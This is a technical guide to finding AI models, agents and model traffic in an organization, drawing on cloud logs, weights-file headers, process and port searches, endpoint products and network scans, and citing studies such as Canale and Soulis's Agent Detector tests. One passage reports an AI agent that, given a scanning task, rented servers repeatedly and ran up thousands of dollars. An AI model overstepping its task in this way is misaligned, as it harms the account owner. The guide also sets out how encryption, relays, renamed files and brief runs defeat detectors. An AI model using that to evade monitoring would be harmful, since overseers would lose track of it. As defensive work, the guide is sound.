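Even professional investigators cannot always tell why someone started a cloud machine. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs a break-in at an AWS customer in November 2025. The intruders started a p4d.24xlarge instance, which costs $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes. They also left a script that seemed designed for training a model. Brucato and Clark could not determine whether the intruders wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.

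The machine type limits the size of the model that could be running, though thousands of published models would fit. The machine's eight GPUs have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for at most 160 billion weights at two bytes each, or several times as many after quantization.

Storage logs can narrow it down further if the weights came from the company's own cloud storage. AWS classes reading a stored file as a data event, which it doesn't log by default. An organization worried about theft of its models should pay to log reads of the folders that hold them. The log would then link an identity to a specific weights file, which is about as close as a cloud log gets to detecting a stolen model. For everything else, someone has to look inside the machine or work out what its GPUs are computing.

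### AWS Security Hub's AI inventory

AWS sells a product that does part of this search. It added an AI inventory to Security Hub, its dashboard for security problems, on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Automatically Detecting AI Assets* (2026). AWS's *AI Inventory in Security Hub* divides the resources the inventory finds into managed and self-hosted.

Managed discovery is the simpler half because customers only have to enable Security Hub. It reads AWS Config, which records how each resource is set up, and picks out certain resource types from Bedrock, SageMaker and AgentCore (AWS's service for running agents).

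Self-hosted discovery covers models, servers and agents that customers run on machines they rent, as well as calls to outside AI services. It depends on two other AWS products, which the customer must also enable. Amazon Inspector scans machines and container images (packaged programs ready to run) and lists the software in each in a software bill of materials (SBOM). One of Inspector's scanning modes doesn't collect enough detail, so a customer can have Inspector running and still find no self-hosted models. Amazon GuardDuty supplies records of DNS lookups, the requests a program makes to turn a name such as api.openai.com into a network address.

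| Self-hosted type | What Security Hub looks for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hugging Face and Ollama models | Only in the default cache folders or in folders that the customer has configured |
| Inference server | Twelve or so named programs, including vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp | Only supported software |
| Agent | OpenClaw | No other agents |
| Outside service | DNS lookups for known AI providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Only from EC2 machines |

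Each detection starts from a primary signal, such as a component in an SBOM. Security Hub then looks for supporting signals and adds the resource to the inventory only if the combined evidence passes a confidence threshold. AWS uses the threshold to limit false positives, which in effect trades some recall for precision. Its documentation doesn't give the threshold's value or any measured recall or precision, and customers can't see the candidates that fell short. To measure recall, customers would have to plant known models.

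Every self-hosted resource also gets a canonical identifier that describes the resource regardless of where it runs. For one version of Meta's Llama 3, it is `model/pkg:huggingface/meta-llama/llama-3-8b`. Copies on different machines share this identifier, so the security team can list every machine that has one. Because the identifier comes from the model's published name rather than its file contents, a fine-tuned copy saved under a new name would probably not appear in that list.

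Security Hub detects self-hosted models only on EC2 (AWS's virtual machines) and in ECR (its store for container images). It doesn't cover AWS Lambda, which runs short programs without a dedicated machine. It also doesn't link container images to the machines that run them. One image containing a model server may be running in forty places or none, so the inventory totals are not a count of model instances.

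Security Hub doesn't attribute calls that programs make to outside providers from Lambda, SageMaker or AWS's main container services, where many companies run their newer programs. Even on EC2, a lookup only shows that a machine asked for a provider's address, not which model the program called or whether it called one at all.

The product should be fairly good at finding forgotten and unsanctioned servers on EC2, because their files are usually in the default folders. It is weak against theft and disguise. Its documented coverage does not include a stolen model in an unusual folder, although it may still detect the inference server that loads the model.

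As far as AWS's August 2026 documentation shows, the inventory has changed little since its launch and still uses the same signals and setup. Security Hub began to cover Azure resources in July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but its detection of self-hosted AI is still limited to EC2 and ECR. Microsoft and Google offer their own AI discovery in Defender for Cloud and Security Command Center. AWS documents which kinds of machine Security Hub covers, which folders it searches and how it detects outside calls, and a buyer should ask the same about either of the other products.

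### Stolen credentials

Some of the model calls in a company's logs may come from strangers who copied a cloud credential and are running models at the company's expense. Researchers at the security firm Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in 2024. The thief uses the models without taking their weights, and no new model instance appears on the company's machines. LLMjacking makes money faster than older kinds of cloud theft, such as cryptocurrency mining, because the thief can sell model calls directly instead of starting machines and keeping them running for days.

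InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers copied long-lived access keys from one of its servers, used them to call Claude models on Bedrock, and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day. The agency had been trying out a chatbot on Haiku, a cheap Claude model, and expected a bill below $100, but its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock. It discovered the theft when its card was charged.

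At a steady rate, $14,000 a day is about $580 an hour. AWS's billing data lags by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts rely on the same data, so a warning may come after the money is spent. CloudTrail records a call within minutes. If someone had set an alert for unexpected callers or models and cut off the keys within 15 minutes, the loss would have been roughly $150, assuming the calls went through the address CloudTrail covers by default.

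A startup of three developers in Mexico was hit harder than the agency. It usually spent about $180 a month with Google but was charged $82,314 for calls to Gemini models on 11 and 12 February 2026, according to Techzine. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who feared bankruptcy if Google insisted on payment.

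An analyst can spot stolen model access in the audit log before it shows up in the bill. In the break-in that Brucato and Clark investigated, the intruders first checked whether prompt logging was on. It was off, but CloudTrail still recorded their later calls to nine models, which ranged from Claude Opus 4 to an image generator. Brucato and Clark treat calls to models that nobody in the account normally uses as a red flag, and a register makes these easy to check for because it lists who should be calling which models. The analyst should also total the calls for the whole account, because these intruders spread their activity over 19 identities and a limit on each user's calls might not have caught them.

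In July 2026, AWS began selling a detector for this kind of theft, GuardDuty AI Protection. It looks for anomalies in model calls on Bedrock and SageMaker, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fleshes out Security Hub with AI workload protection, Microsoft Azure support*.

### Billing records

Billing data is slow to appear, but it shows model use even when an administrator has left optional logs off, because the provider still charges for the calls. Microsoft says Azure's cost pages break charges down by deployed model after a delay of about five hours.

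An even more direct check is to compare Azure's automatic request counts with the insurer's own call logs. If Azure records 50,000 model requests from the insurer in November and the logs contain 38,000, the other 12,000 probably went to a resource where nobody had added the diagnostic setting. The analyst can split Azure's count by deployment to find which one.

Bills also reveal machines that software has started. In May 2026, a network hobbyist gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan a small experimental network. The agent rented five large servers and then repeated the setup several times, according to InfoQ. The hobbyist found out a day later from a $6,531 card charge, which AWS reduced to $1,894. An alert on new machines would have caught this within minutes.

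Such charges are easy to spot in a small account. At a company that spends $2 million a month on cloud services, the agency's $14,000 would be less than 1% of the bill, so the company should set separate alerts for spending on model services, preferably for each account.

Card statements and expense claims can reveal subscriptions bought outside the cloud accounts from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not tools that employees pay for themselves. The cloud bill is also little help if an administrator runs a private model on a GPU machine that the company rents by the year, because the price stays the same. The only way to find that model is to examine the machine.

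## Searching disks, containers and processes for models

To find models on a machine, organizations search its disks for weights files, its container images for inference software, and its running processes for loaded models. Scripts that call hosted models need a separate search.

### Weights files

GGUF and safetensors are two of the most common formats for downloaded models. People who run small quantized models with Ollama or LM Studio mostly use GGUF. A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF" (47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal). According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, the format version comes next, followed by the number of tensors (named blocks of weights) and a list of facts about the model. The list must include the architecture, such as "llama", but the model's name, author and size are optional.

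A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header, a text list of every tensor with its shape and number type. The format has no fixed opening letters to search for, but a scanner can check whether the length is plausible and whether a valid list follows. *Metadata Parsing*, from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, shows how to count a model's weights from the header alone. Hugging Face's file for GPT-2, an early language model, has 137 million weights at four bytes each, so it should take up about 548 megabytes.

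The same arithmetic works for any model:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

File size is a good way to shortlist files that might be models. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each needs about 4 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion weights at 16 bits needs about 140. Quantized files are usually a little larger than this because they also contain scaling factors. If a laptop has 300,000 files and only 60 are larger than 500 megabytes, the scanner needs to read just the beginnings of those 60. It has to read them because a 4-gigabyte file could hold 8 billion weights at 4 bits, 2 billion at 16 bits, or a video.

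A size limit will miss adapters, though. An adapter is a small file of changes that a program applies to a base model, and people often fine-tune models by creating one. Suppose an engineer has a public model and a 50-megabyte adapter trained on the insurer's claims. The scan finds the public model, whose hash matches the published one, but skips the adapter, which is the only file that contains anything learned from the company's data. The scanner should therefore check headers on smaller files too, at least in folders where it has already found a model. The scanner will also raise some false alarms, because a GGUF file can contain a vocabulary and no weights.

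Default folders are the quickest place to look. Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense*, a guide from a maker of log-analysis software, lists the folders for three programs that run local models, with `~/.ollama` for Ollama, `~/.cache/lm-studio` for LM Studio and `~/jan` for Jan. Hugging Face's download tool uses `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, but a user can move that folder by changing one setting. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that the tool keeps each file in a `blobs` folder, under a name derived from its contents, and puts a link with the familiar name, such as `model.safetensors`, in another folder. A search for ordinary files ending in `.safetensors` will therefore skip the link and won't recognize the real file.

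Each search method fails on different changes to a file. The table assumes that the scan covers every disk and that the file has only one change.

| Change to the file | By name | By default folder | By size | By header | By exact hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Moved | Works | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Split into standard numbered parts | Works | Works | Usually works | Works | Fails, unless the register has a hash for each part |
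| Cut into arbitrary pieces | May fail | Works | May fail | Finds the first piece at most | Fails |
| Encrypted | May fail | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Quantized or fine-tuned | Works | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

The standard file name for each part of a split model includes the part's number and the total, such as `00003-of-00009`. An analyst who finds only four of the nine parts knows the rest are missing or on another machine.

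A header search should find most forgotten and unsanctioned models, because nobody has altered their files to avoid detection. It will also find a stolen model if the thief has only renamed the file, although the header may not show which model it is. The search can't detect encrypted weights, but an unexplained 140-gigabyte file is still worth investigating. A program normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the process may be easier to recognize than the file.

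### Container images

Many server programs run in containers, which start from packaged images. A scanner can open an image without running it and list its software in an SBOM (software bill of materials), mainly from the records that package installers leave. If the list includes the model-serving software vLLM, the image can probably serve a model. AWS's AI inventory uses this kind of evidence.

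An SBOM can miss an inference server that a developer copied into the image as a single compiled file, because no installer recorded it. It may also omit the weights, which aren't a software package. Teams often keep weights out of the image, since a 140-gigabyte image is slow to move. The program then fetches them at startup or reads them from shared storage, so the header search should cover that storage too.

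Suppose the insurer has 400 images and the SBOMs of 12 list an inference server. The container platform's records show that three of the 12 are running in seven containers. The security team should compare those seven containers with the register first and leave the nine idle images for later. It should match images to containers by digest, a hash of the image's contents, because a developer can reuse a label such as "latest" for a different image.

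### Running processes

The simplest process search checks program names and command lines. Windows can log each program as it starts, but it includes the full command line only if an administrator enables this. Splunk publishes searches of these logs for program names such as "ollama" and for command lines that mention common AI libraries.

Searching for short names causes false alarms. One of the searches looks for "jan" anywhere in a program's path, so it would match every program that runs from the home folder of an employee called Janet. Another looks for "jan" in file names and could match `sales-jan.xlsx`. Longer patterns avoid this problem, but no pattern for "ollama" will match a copy that someone has renamed.

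The libraries a process has loaded are better evidence than the program's name, because renaming the program doesn't change them. Programs that run GGUF models often load a library with "ggml" or "llama" in its name. This check fails if the developer built the library into the program.

The operating system's records can also link a process to a weights file. GGUF supports memory mapping, which lets a program use a file on disk as if it were part of its memory. The system lists the files each process has mapped, so a scanner can check the headers of the large ones. On Linux, if someone deletes a mapped file, it stays on the list, marked as deleted. The server in the first example kept running after the analyst removed its file, and this check would catch it if it had mapped the weights.

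A port number helps identify a model server when little other software uses that port. Splunk lists 11434 for Ollama, 1234 for LM Studio and 4891 for GPT4All, which also runs local models. It lists 8080 and 8000 for llama.cpp, the engine inside Ollama and LM Studio, but plenty of ordinary web software uses those two ports. Searching the machine itself works better here than scanning the network, because the operating system lists which process owns each port.

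Memory use is the hardest evidence for a running model to avoid leaving, because its weights have to be held somewhere. GPU drivers can usually report how much accelerator memory each process holds, and a process called "report-sync" that holds 38 gigabytes is worth investigating. High memory use doesn't prove that a process is running a model, since a scientific simulation may hold just as much. It doesn't give the model's size either, because some inference servers reserve most of the accelerator's memory in advance. The check also misses models that run on ordinary processors. Splunk considers a recent laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory enough for small ones.

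### Nine kinds of agent and six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program, to find agents that call hosted models. It also looks for local models.

They divide the evidence into six layers: software identity (such as file names and publishers' signatures), running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration, and history. The table shows the layers they consider the main evidence for each of their nine classes, which include the infrastructure that agents depend on.

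| Class | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, processes, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| AI extensions for other editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
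| Local model programs | Ollama | All six |
| AI browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | LangChain-style libraries | Network, installation |
| Homemade agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Processes, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers | Processes, configuration |

Commercial products leave many traces. On the test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script with similar behavior left evidence in two layers, by connecting to a model provider and starting a command shell. Windows also recorded that Python had run, but that record doesn't identify an agent because Python runs many other kinds of programs.

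### Why behavior alone is not enough

Security products often recognize malware by its behavior, but this method could confuse agents with ordinary software. Agents stay connected to a remote service and run commands between messages. Installing a software package also involves downloading data and running commands, as do many administrators' scripts.

Canale and Soulis make this argument formally. For a program *p*, let β(*p*) be its observable behavior, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections. Let ι(*p*) be the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioral twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). For any detector *f* that uses only β, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or raises a false alarm on *b*.

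Canale and Soulis say that their result follows directly from the definitions. Its importance depends on how many near-twins ordinary computers run and how much behavior a detector can observe. Hosted models often send their answers in small pieces with a recognizable rhythm, which researchers already use to analyze encrypted traffic. A detector that measured this rhythm might distinguish many real agents from ordinary scripts. Canale and Soulis accept this possibility and leave it for later work.

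A chat program and an agent may connect to the same model, so identifying the model doesn't show which of them is running. Agent Detector's main rule for homemade agents therefore requires both that the process is communicating with a model and that it has started a shell or another program that runs commands.

### What the test found

Canale and Soulis's laptop test used 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents sent harmless commands to a shell and contacted a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key, so the provider rejected every request. One agent used a simulated local model, one controlled a browser instead of a shell, and one worked only intermittently. The AI components were a process with an inference library, an MCP server on its own, and a program that called a model but had no tools. The harmless workloads were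 three behavioral twins, five common developer tasks and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting it didn't use.

They compared Agent Detector with three simple detectors. A signature detector looked for the program names of known AI products. The "interpreter rule" flagged any Python, Node.js or similar process that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The "any-process rule" was the same but applied to every program. The table counts the majority result of the five runs:

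| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Signature detector | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The signature detector could only score zero, because none of the synthetic agents was a commercial product. It did find real AI products on the same laptop. Both behavioral rules flagged the three twins and an ordinary package installation. They missed the agent with the local model and the one that controlled a browser. The interpreter rule also missed an agent whose interpreter had a different file name. Agent Detector also found all three AI components, which don't count toward precision or recall.

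Canale and Soulis warn that the perfect score overstates how well their detector works. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. They had also used the test to improve the detector. An earlier version raised a false alarm on the script with the inherited setting and missed all four agents whose providers shared a content-delivery network with other services. An error in how the detector looked up recent network names caused those four misses. Canale and Soulis had first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but a run with those rights missed them too.

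Agent Detector also benefited from scanning within seconds of each agent's start, when Windows usually still had a record of the provider's name. That record expires, and in a separate experiment with the four shared-network providers, the detector couldn't identify any connection after 295 seconds. If an agent kept one such connection open for an hour, a scan at a random moment would have at most an 8% chance of recognizing the provider. The detector can recognize connections to Anthropic at any time because Anthropic publishes a range of network addresses that only its service uses.

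Recall was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval that goes down to 0.74. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, recall was 0.92.

Three further cases, which they left out of the scores, defeated Agent Detector every time:

- One agent reached its model through a relay that was neither in the detector's list nor in any setting it could read. Both behavioral rules caught this agent, but they would also have flagged its twin.
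- Another ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan.
- A third ran inside a virtual machine on the laptop, where the Windows lists of processes and connections don't reach.

The five-second agent is probably the most important miss, because many homemade scripts finish that quickly without anyone trying to hide them.

### How often to scan

The intermittent agent made a call every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds later. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times, or 0.38 of the time. Each scan therefore had a 0.62 chance of missing it. If five scans are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

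1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.91

The 0.38 comes from only 40 scans, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.23 to 0.54. For five scans, that gives a range of about 0.73 to 0.98.

Scans and agent calls may not be independent if both follow regular schedules. In the main test, each happened at nearly the same point in every run. The detector caught the agent when the third scan began less than about 26 seconds into the run. When that scan began up to a second later, the connection had already closed and the detector missed the agent. This timing explains why the detector caught the agent in three of five runs with standard rights and none of five with administrator rights, although the rights themselves made no difference.

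In the worst case, every scan falls at the same point in the agent's cycle. Five scans are then no more likely to detect the agent than one, and the chance of detection stays at 0.38. A script that works for the first ten minutes of each hour could indefinitely escape an hourly scan at half past. Scanning at a random minute each hour avoids this.

The 0.38 chance also applies only while the agent is working. If it worked for a tenth of the day at unpredictable times, each random scan would have about a 4% chance of catching it, and five scans only about an 18% chance. Reaching a 0.91 chance would take about 62 scans, or more than two and a half days of hourly scanning on a machine that is always on.

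One scan used about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes a day. Even at that frequency, scans wouldn't reliably catch an agent that runs for five seconds. Catching such brief runs requires continuous logs of new processes, name lookups and connections. Canale and Soulis recommend combining these logs with periodic scans, which also read configuration and installation records, but they didn't test the combination.

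### What endpoint products cover

Several security companies sell software that looks for AI on employees' computers. Netskope documents a scanner that runs every 60 minutes by default, and Commvault's *Viewing Detected AI Agents on Laptops* describes a check every 12 hours. Microsoft offers agent discovery in Defender for Endpoint as a preview. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026) covers Bitdefender GravityZone, though it reads like the vendor's own description.

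| Product | Systems | What it recognizes | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope Client | Windows, macOS | Eight named agents, four local model programs, MCP servers, browser and editor extensions | Only products on its list; only the active user's browser and editor profiles |
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Windows, with macOS support announced | More than 20 named agents, including Ollama Desktop; MCP configurations | Only supported agents |
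| Bitdefender GravityZone | Windows | More than 50 agents, 70,000 add-on skills, local model programs, MCP servers | Does not inspect model weights or full file contents |
| Commvault | Laptops | Installed AI tools, with version and location | Only supported tools |

The macOS support comes from a separate Microsoft announcement.

The products also count different things. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 folders on one laptop has one entry. Netskope can list the name, size and format of each model a local program has loaded, when it can discover them. If the developer also had three models loaded in Ollama, Netskope might list all three while Microsoft listed one Ollama program. Netskope's list is therefore more useful for a register of model instances.

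Netskope doesn't detect models inside a virtual machine or a separate container unless its client is also installed there. Servers need a separate agent, which Netskope also sells. Some packaged apps don't appear until someone has opened them once. In Netskope's *AI Inventory*, the user field is blank if nobody used the tool during the period on screen, which can be as short as 24 hours, so an analyst could easily mistake a tool that is used weekly for a forgotten deployment.

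These products should be good at finding unapproved copies of popular tools, which probably make up most of what employees install. They are a poor choice for finding homemade scripts, because all four depend largely on lists of known products. The zero in Canale and Soulis's test doesn't estimate these products' recall, because the signature detector tested there checked only program names, while the commercial products use more evidence. A buyer could run a harmless homemade agent on a test laptop and see whether the product reports it.

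### What employees should know

Scanning every laptop every hour is a form of employee surveillance, even if the scanner never reads a prompt. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their hourly findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Process searches can also expose passwords and keys in command lines, and disk searches may collect the names of private files.

Their detector records that a key exists but not its value, and it doesn't read conversations or documents. They still advise organizations in the European Union to assume they need a formal assessment of the effect on employees' privacy. Employees' consent isn't a sound legal basis, because they can rarely refuse freely. In France, the employer must tell employees about such a tool before using it, and companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

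When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice with the company's AI policy and asks for an acknowledgment, but doesn't block the tool. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking tends to push people toward personal devices, where the employer sees even less. The Melbourne and KPMG figures on bans are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Most employees who use unapproved tools mean well and may not know the rules, and companies already have other software that can block programs.

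Microsoft's scans take the opposite approach. According to its deployment guidance, "end users are not notified or affected". Silent scanning avoids interruptions, but it gives employees no chance to correct an honest mistake. Agent Detector does notify people, but it repeats its notice at every scan while the detected tool remains, so they may soon click through it without reading. Their acknowledgment doesn't prove that they read it either, since any program running under their account could create the same record.

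Notifying the user is a sensible default when a scan finds an unsanctioned tool. The insurer should tell all staff in advance what it scans for and what it keeps. If there are signs of theft or disguise, it should delay the notice until the evidence is secure.

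## Finding model servers and model traffic on the network

Searching a disk or a process list requires access to the machine. A network search also covers machines where the security team can't install anything, such as a contractor's laptop or a server missing from the equipment list. The team can search actively, by sending requests to machines and reading the replies, or passively, by reading records of ordinary network traffic.

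### Scanning for model servers

Suppose the insurance analyst from the first example has opened her Ollama server to colleagues, and her machine has the address 10.20.4.17. A scanner would find the server in four steps:

1. It tries to connect to port 11434, Ollama's default, at every address on the office network. Her machine accepts the connection.
2. It requests the server's front page, as a web browser would.
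3. It compares the reply with a list of known ones. Ollama's is "Ollama is running".
4. It requests `/api/tags`, the address where Ollama lists its stored models.

The main fields of the last reply might be:

```
name           llama3.1:8b
size           4.9 GB
quantization   Q4_K_M
```

That is enough for a provisional register entry, but it describes a stored file, not a model instance. A request to `/api/ps` lists the models loaded in memory. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a blog post by insecurestack (2026), reports that only 8–12% of 254 sampled exposed servers in the European Union had a model loaded at any given time. A scanner should therefore record both the stored models and the loaded ones.

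The requests have to be harmless because Ollama requires no password by default, and other requests to the same port can download or delete models. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year and requested only the model list and version number. An internal scanner should keep to similar limits. It is better to leave prompting the model for a later step, because a prompt could load several gigabytes into memory on a colleague's machine.

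Other server programs have their own telltale replies. These are some of the signatures in Julius, a free scanner that Sportsman describes in *Shadow AI Is Everywhere*:

| Program | Default port | Identifying reply |
|---|---:|---|
| Ollama | 11434 | A model list at `/api/tags` |
| vLLM | 8000 | A model list at `/v1/models`, a reply at `/version` and the server name `uvicorn` |
| llama.cpp | 8080 | A model list that gives the owner as `llamacpp` |
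| LM Studio | 1234 | A model list at `/api/v0/models` |
| LiteLLM | 4000 | A list of healthy endpoints at `/health` |

Many of these programs copy OpenAI's request format so that existing software will work with them. Cisco found the format on 89% of the exposed endpoints in its study. A reply in that format shows that a model service is running but not which program provides it. Julius gives a match on the format a specificity score of 30 out of 100 and a match on LiteLLM's own reply 85, and it reports the higher-scoring match first. Identifying LiteLLM matters for the register because it is a gateway that forwards requests, so the model itself may be on another machine or at an outside company.

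Even an exact match doesn't prove that the machine runs a model, because Ollama can pass requests to models in the cloud. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that returns a believable model list and canned answers without running a model. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) requires evidence of both the program and a model before it counts a server, but a good decoy could supply both. Inside a company, someone can settle the question by checking the machine's memory. The model's name needs checking too, because whoever sets up an Ollama server can rename its models.

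The scan misses any server that accepts connections only from its own machine, as Ollama does in a normal installation. Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, an address every computer uses for itself, and traffic to that address never leaves the machine. A scanner that tries port 11434 at 10.20.4.17 therefore gets no answer, even while the analyst is using the model. According to Xu and colleagues, Ollama's standard Docker setup does open the port to the network, and many tutorials tell users to change the setting for remote access. Scanning therefore tends to find only shared servers, and finding private ones requires searching the machine itself.

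Internal firewalls can also block the scanner, so it should run from inside each part of the network. Trying every address is impractical on IPv6, the newer addressing system, because a standard subnet has 2⁶⁴ addresses. Scanning them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. The scanner needs a list of active addresses from the routers instead.

### Why internet-wide counts disagree

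Several groups have counted the Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Some, including Xu and colleagues, ran their own scans. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, published a one-day count in *Ollama Drama* (2025), and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) gives a 293-day total from a joint project with Censys. Others searched an index that a scanning company had already compiled. Hou, Han and colleagues used FOFA in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), while Cisco, insecurestack, and Elzer and colleagues took their counts from Shodan.

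| Source | Date or period | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA index | 155,423 |
| Xu and colleagues | 25 April 2025 | Scan of the default port | 16,821 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan index | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Scan of all ports | 21,100 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Repeated scans | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | Year to 13 February 2026 | Daily scans of the default port | 152,137 |
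| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Scan of the default port | 16,059 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan index | Over 25,000 |
| Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | Shodan index | Nearly 20,000 |

The two long studies have high totals because they counted every address they ever saw. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, while the busiest 13% produced 76% of its observations. In Xu and colleagues' data, 26% of addresses appeared on a single day, and about 6% of the population was replaced every day. One machine can also appear under several addresses, so a home computer whose address changes every week would add 52 to a year's total.

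Office networks reassign addresses, so the team should match scan results to machines by something more permanent, such as a device certificate or an equipment number. It should also scan often, because a weekly scan has about a one-in-seven chance of catching a server that runs for one day.

Indexes can overcount or undercount. Hou and colleagues' total is nine times what Xu and colleagues found by scanning five days later, probably in large part because an index can keep entries for servers that have moved or shut down. Cisco's count is about a twentieth of what Censys found in the same month. When insecurestack repeated Cisco's query seven months later, the total had risen 22-fold, and insecurestack argued that better indexing can't explain the whole increase. Better indexing probably explains most of it, because Xu and colleagues' daily count rose by only about 40% between July 2025 and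 February 2026. A company can use an index as a free extra check on its public addresses, but finding nothing there is weak evidence that it has no exposed servers.

Decoys also inflate the counts. Censys became suspicious because over 70% of the hosts it found in one Amazon network offered 49 or more services each, while none at the German hosting company Hetzner offered more than 26. Removing every host with more than 45 services cut the total from 21,100 to about 10,600. Many security teams run their own decoys, and the register should list them so that nobody investigates them by mistake.

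More than 25% of the Ollama servers that Censys found were not on the default port, 11434, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. Some used ordinary web ports such as 443, and others used a neighboring number such as 11435. The share inside a company may differ, but checking every port is practical if the team does it less often. At 1,000 connection attempts a second, checking one port on 2,000 machines takes two seconds. Checking all 65,535 ports on those machines takes 131 million attempts, or about 36 hours. The team could check the usual ports every hour and all of them every weekend.

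Many exposed servers seem to be forgotten, judging by their version numbers. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions with any of five known security flaws. By the end of the study, 30% to 65% had disappeared, depending on the flaw, and at most 2.9% had upgraded. An old version number is a good reason to check whether a server still has an owner. The check is urgent if the server is open to the internet, because strangers constantly look for these servers. Elzer and colleagues' four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in 84 days.

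### DNS records, server names and proxy logs

Scanning the company's machines can't find calls to hosted models, so the team has to read traffic records. A call usually starts with a DNS lookup of the provider's address. The program then opens an encrypted connection, and the first message it sends normally includes the server's name in readable form. Many companies also send web traffic through a proxy, which logs every destination.

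An analyst compares these names with a catalogue of AI services. Canale and Soulis compiled one with 184 entries, including 50 for model providers, 25 for aggregators and 7 for publicly known relays. They report that Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps covers more than 31,000 applications of all kinds but, by design, can't discover any that aren't in its catalogue. If the insurer's DNS log shows 14 machines looking up `api.anthropic.com` in a week, and the register lists approved programs on nine of them, the analyst has five machines to check.

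The catalogue should also include download sites. A private Ollama server produces no outside traffic once it has its model, so a lookup of Ollama's download registry may be the only trace it leaves on the network. Lookups of Hugging Face are weaker evidence because people also visit that site for other reasons.

Four common situations weaken these records:

| Record | Relay | Shared delivery network | Encrypted server name | Laptop off the network |
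|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | Gives only the relay's name | Still works | Works if the company's DNS server handles the lookup | Missed, unless the laptop still uses that server |
| Server name in the connection | Gives only the relay's name | Still works | Hidden | Missed |
| Destination address | Gives only the relay's address | Can't separate AI from other services | Still works | Missed |
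| Proxy log | Gives only the relay's name | Still works | Usually works if programs must connect through the proxy | Missed, unless the laptop has a proxy client |

Relays are the hardest problem because they affect every row. If an employee sets up a private relay under an ordinary-looking name, no catalogue will include it. Aggregators are a milder problem because their names are in the catalogues, but the log doesn't show which of their hundreds of models a program used.

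Encrypted server names are easier to deal with. A published standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name in the connection's first message, but not the DNS lookup before it. Canale and Soulis cite the standard's own warning that it can't by itself protect a server's identity if lookups or addresses remain visible. A company can therefore keep much of its visibility into server names by requiring work machines to use its own DNS server and blocking others.

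On laptops, the company needs either a proxy client or software that runs the endpoint searches described earlier. Unlike network records, the endpoint searches can also show which program made a call.

Traffic records can also help find model servers inside the company. Flow records list which machines connected and how much data they exchanged. If 30 machines connect to port 11434 on the analyst's computer between two scans, the flow records will show those connections even if she closes the port before the second scan.

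### Recognizing models by packet size and timing

Encryption hides the content of traffic but not the size, direction and timing of its packets. In principle, a detector could use these features to recognize a streamed answer from a model even when the destination is an unknown relay.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system for identifying AI agents from their network traffic. AgentPrint divides each conversation into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction. A neural network then learns the pattern for each agent. In a test on 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, AgentPrint reached an average F1 score of 0.866 across the agents. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

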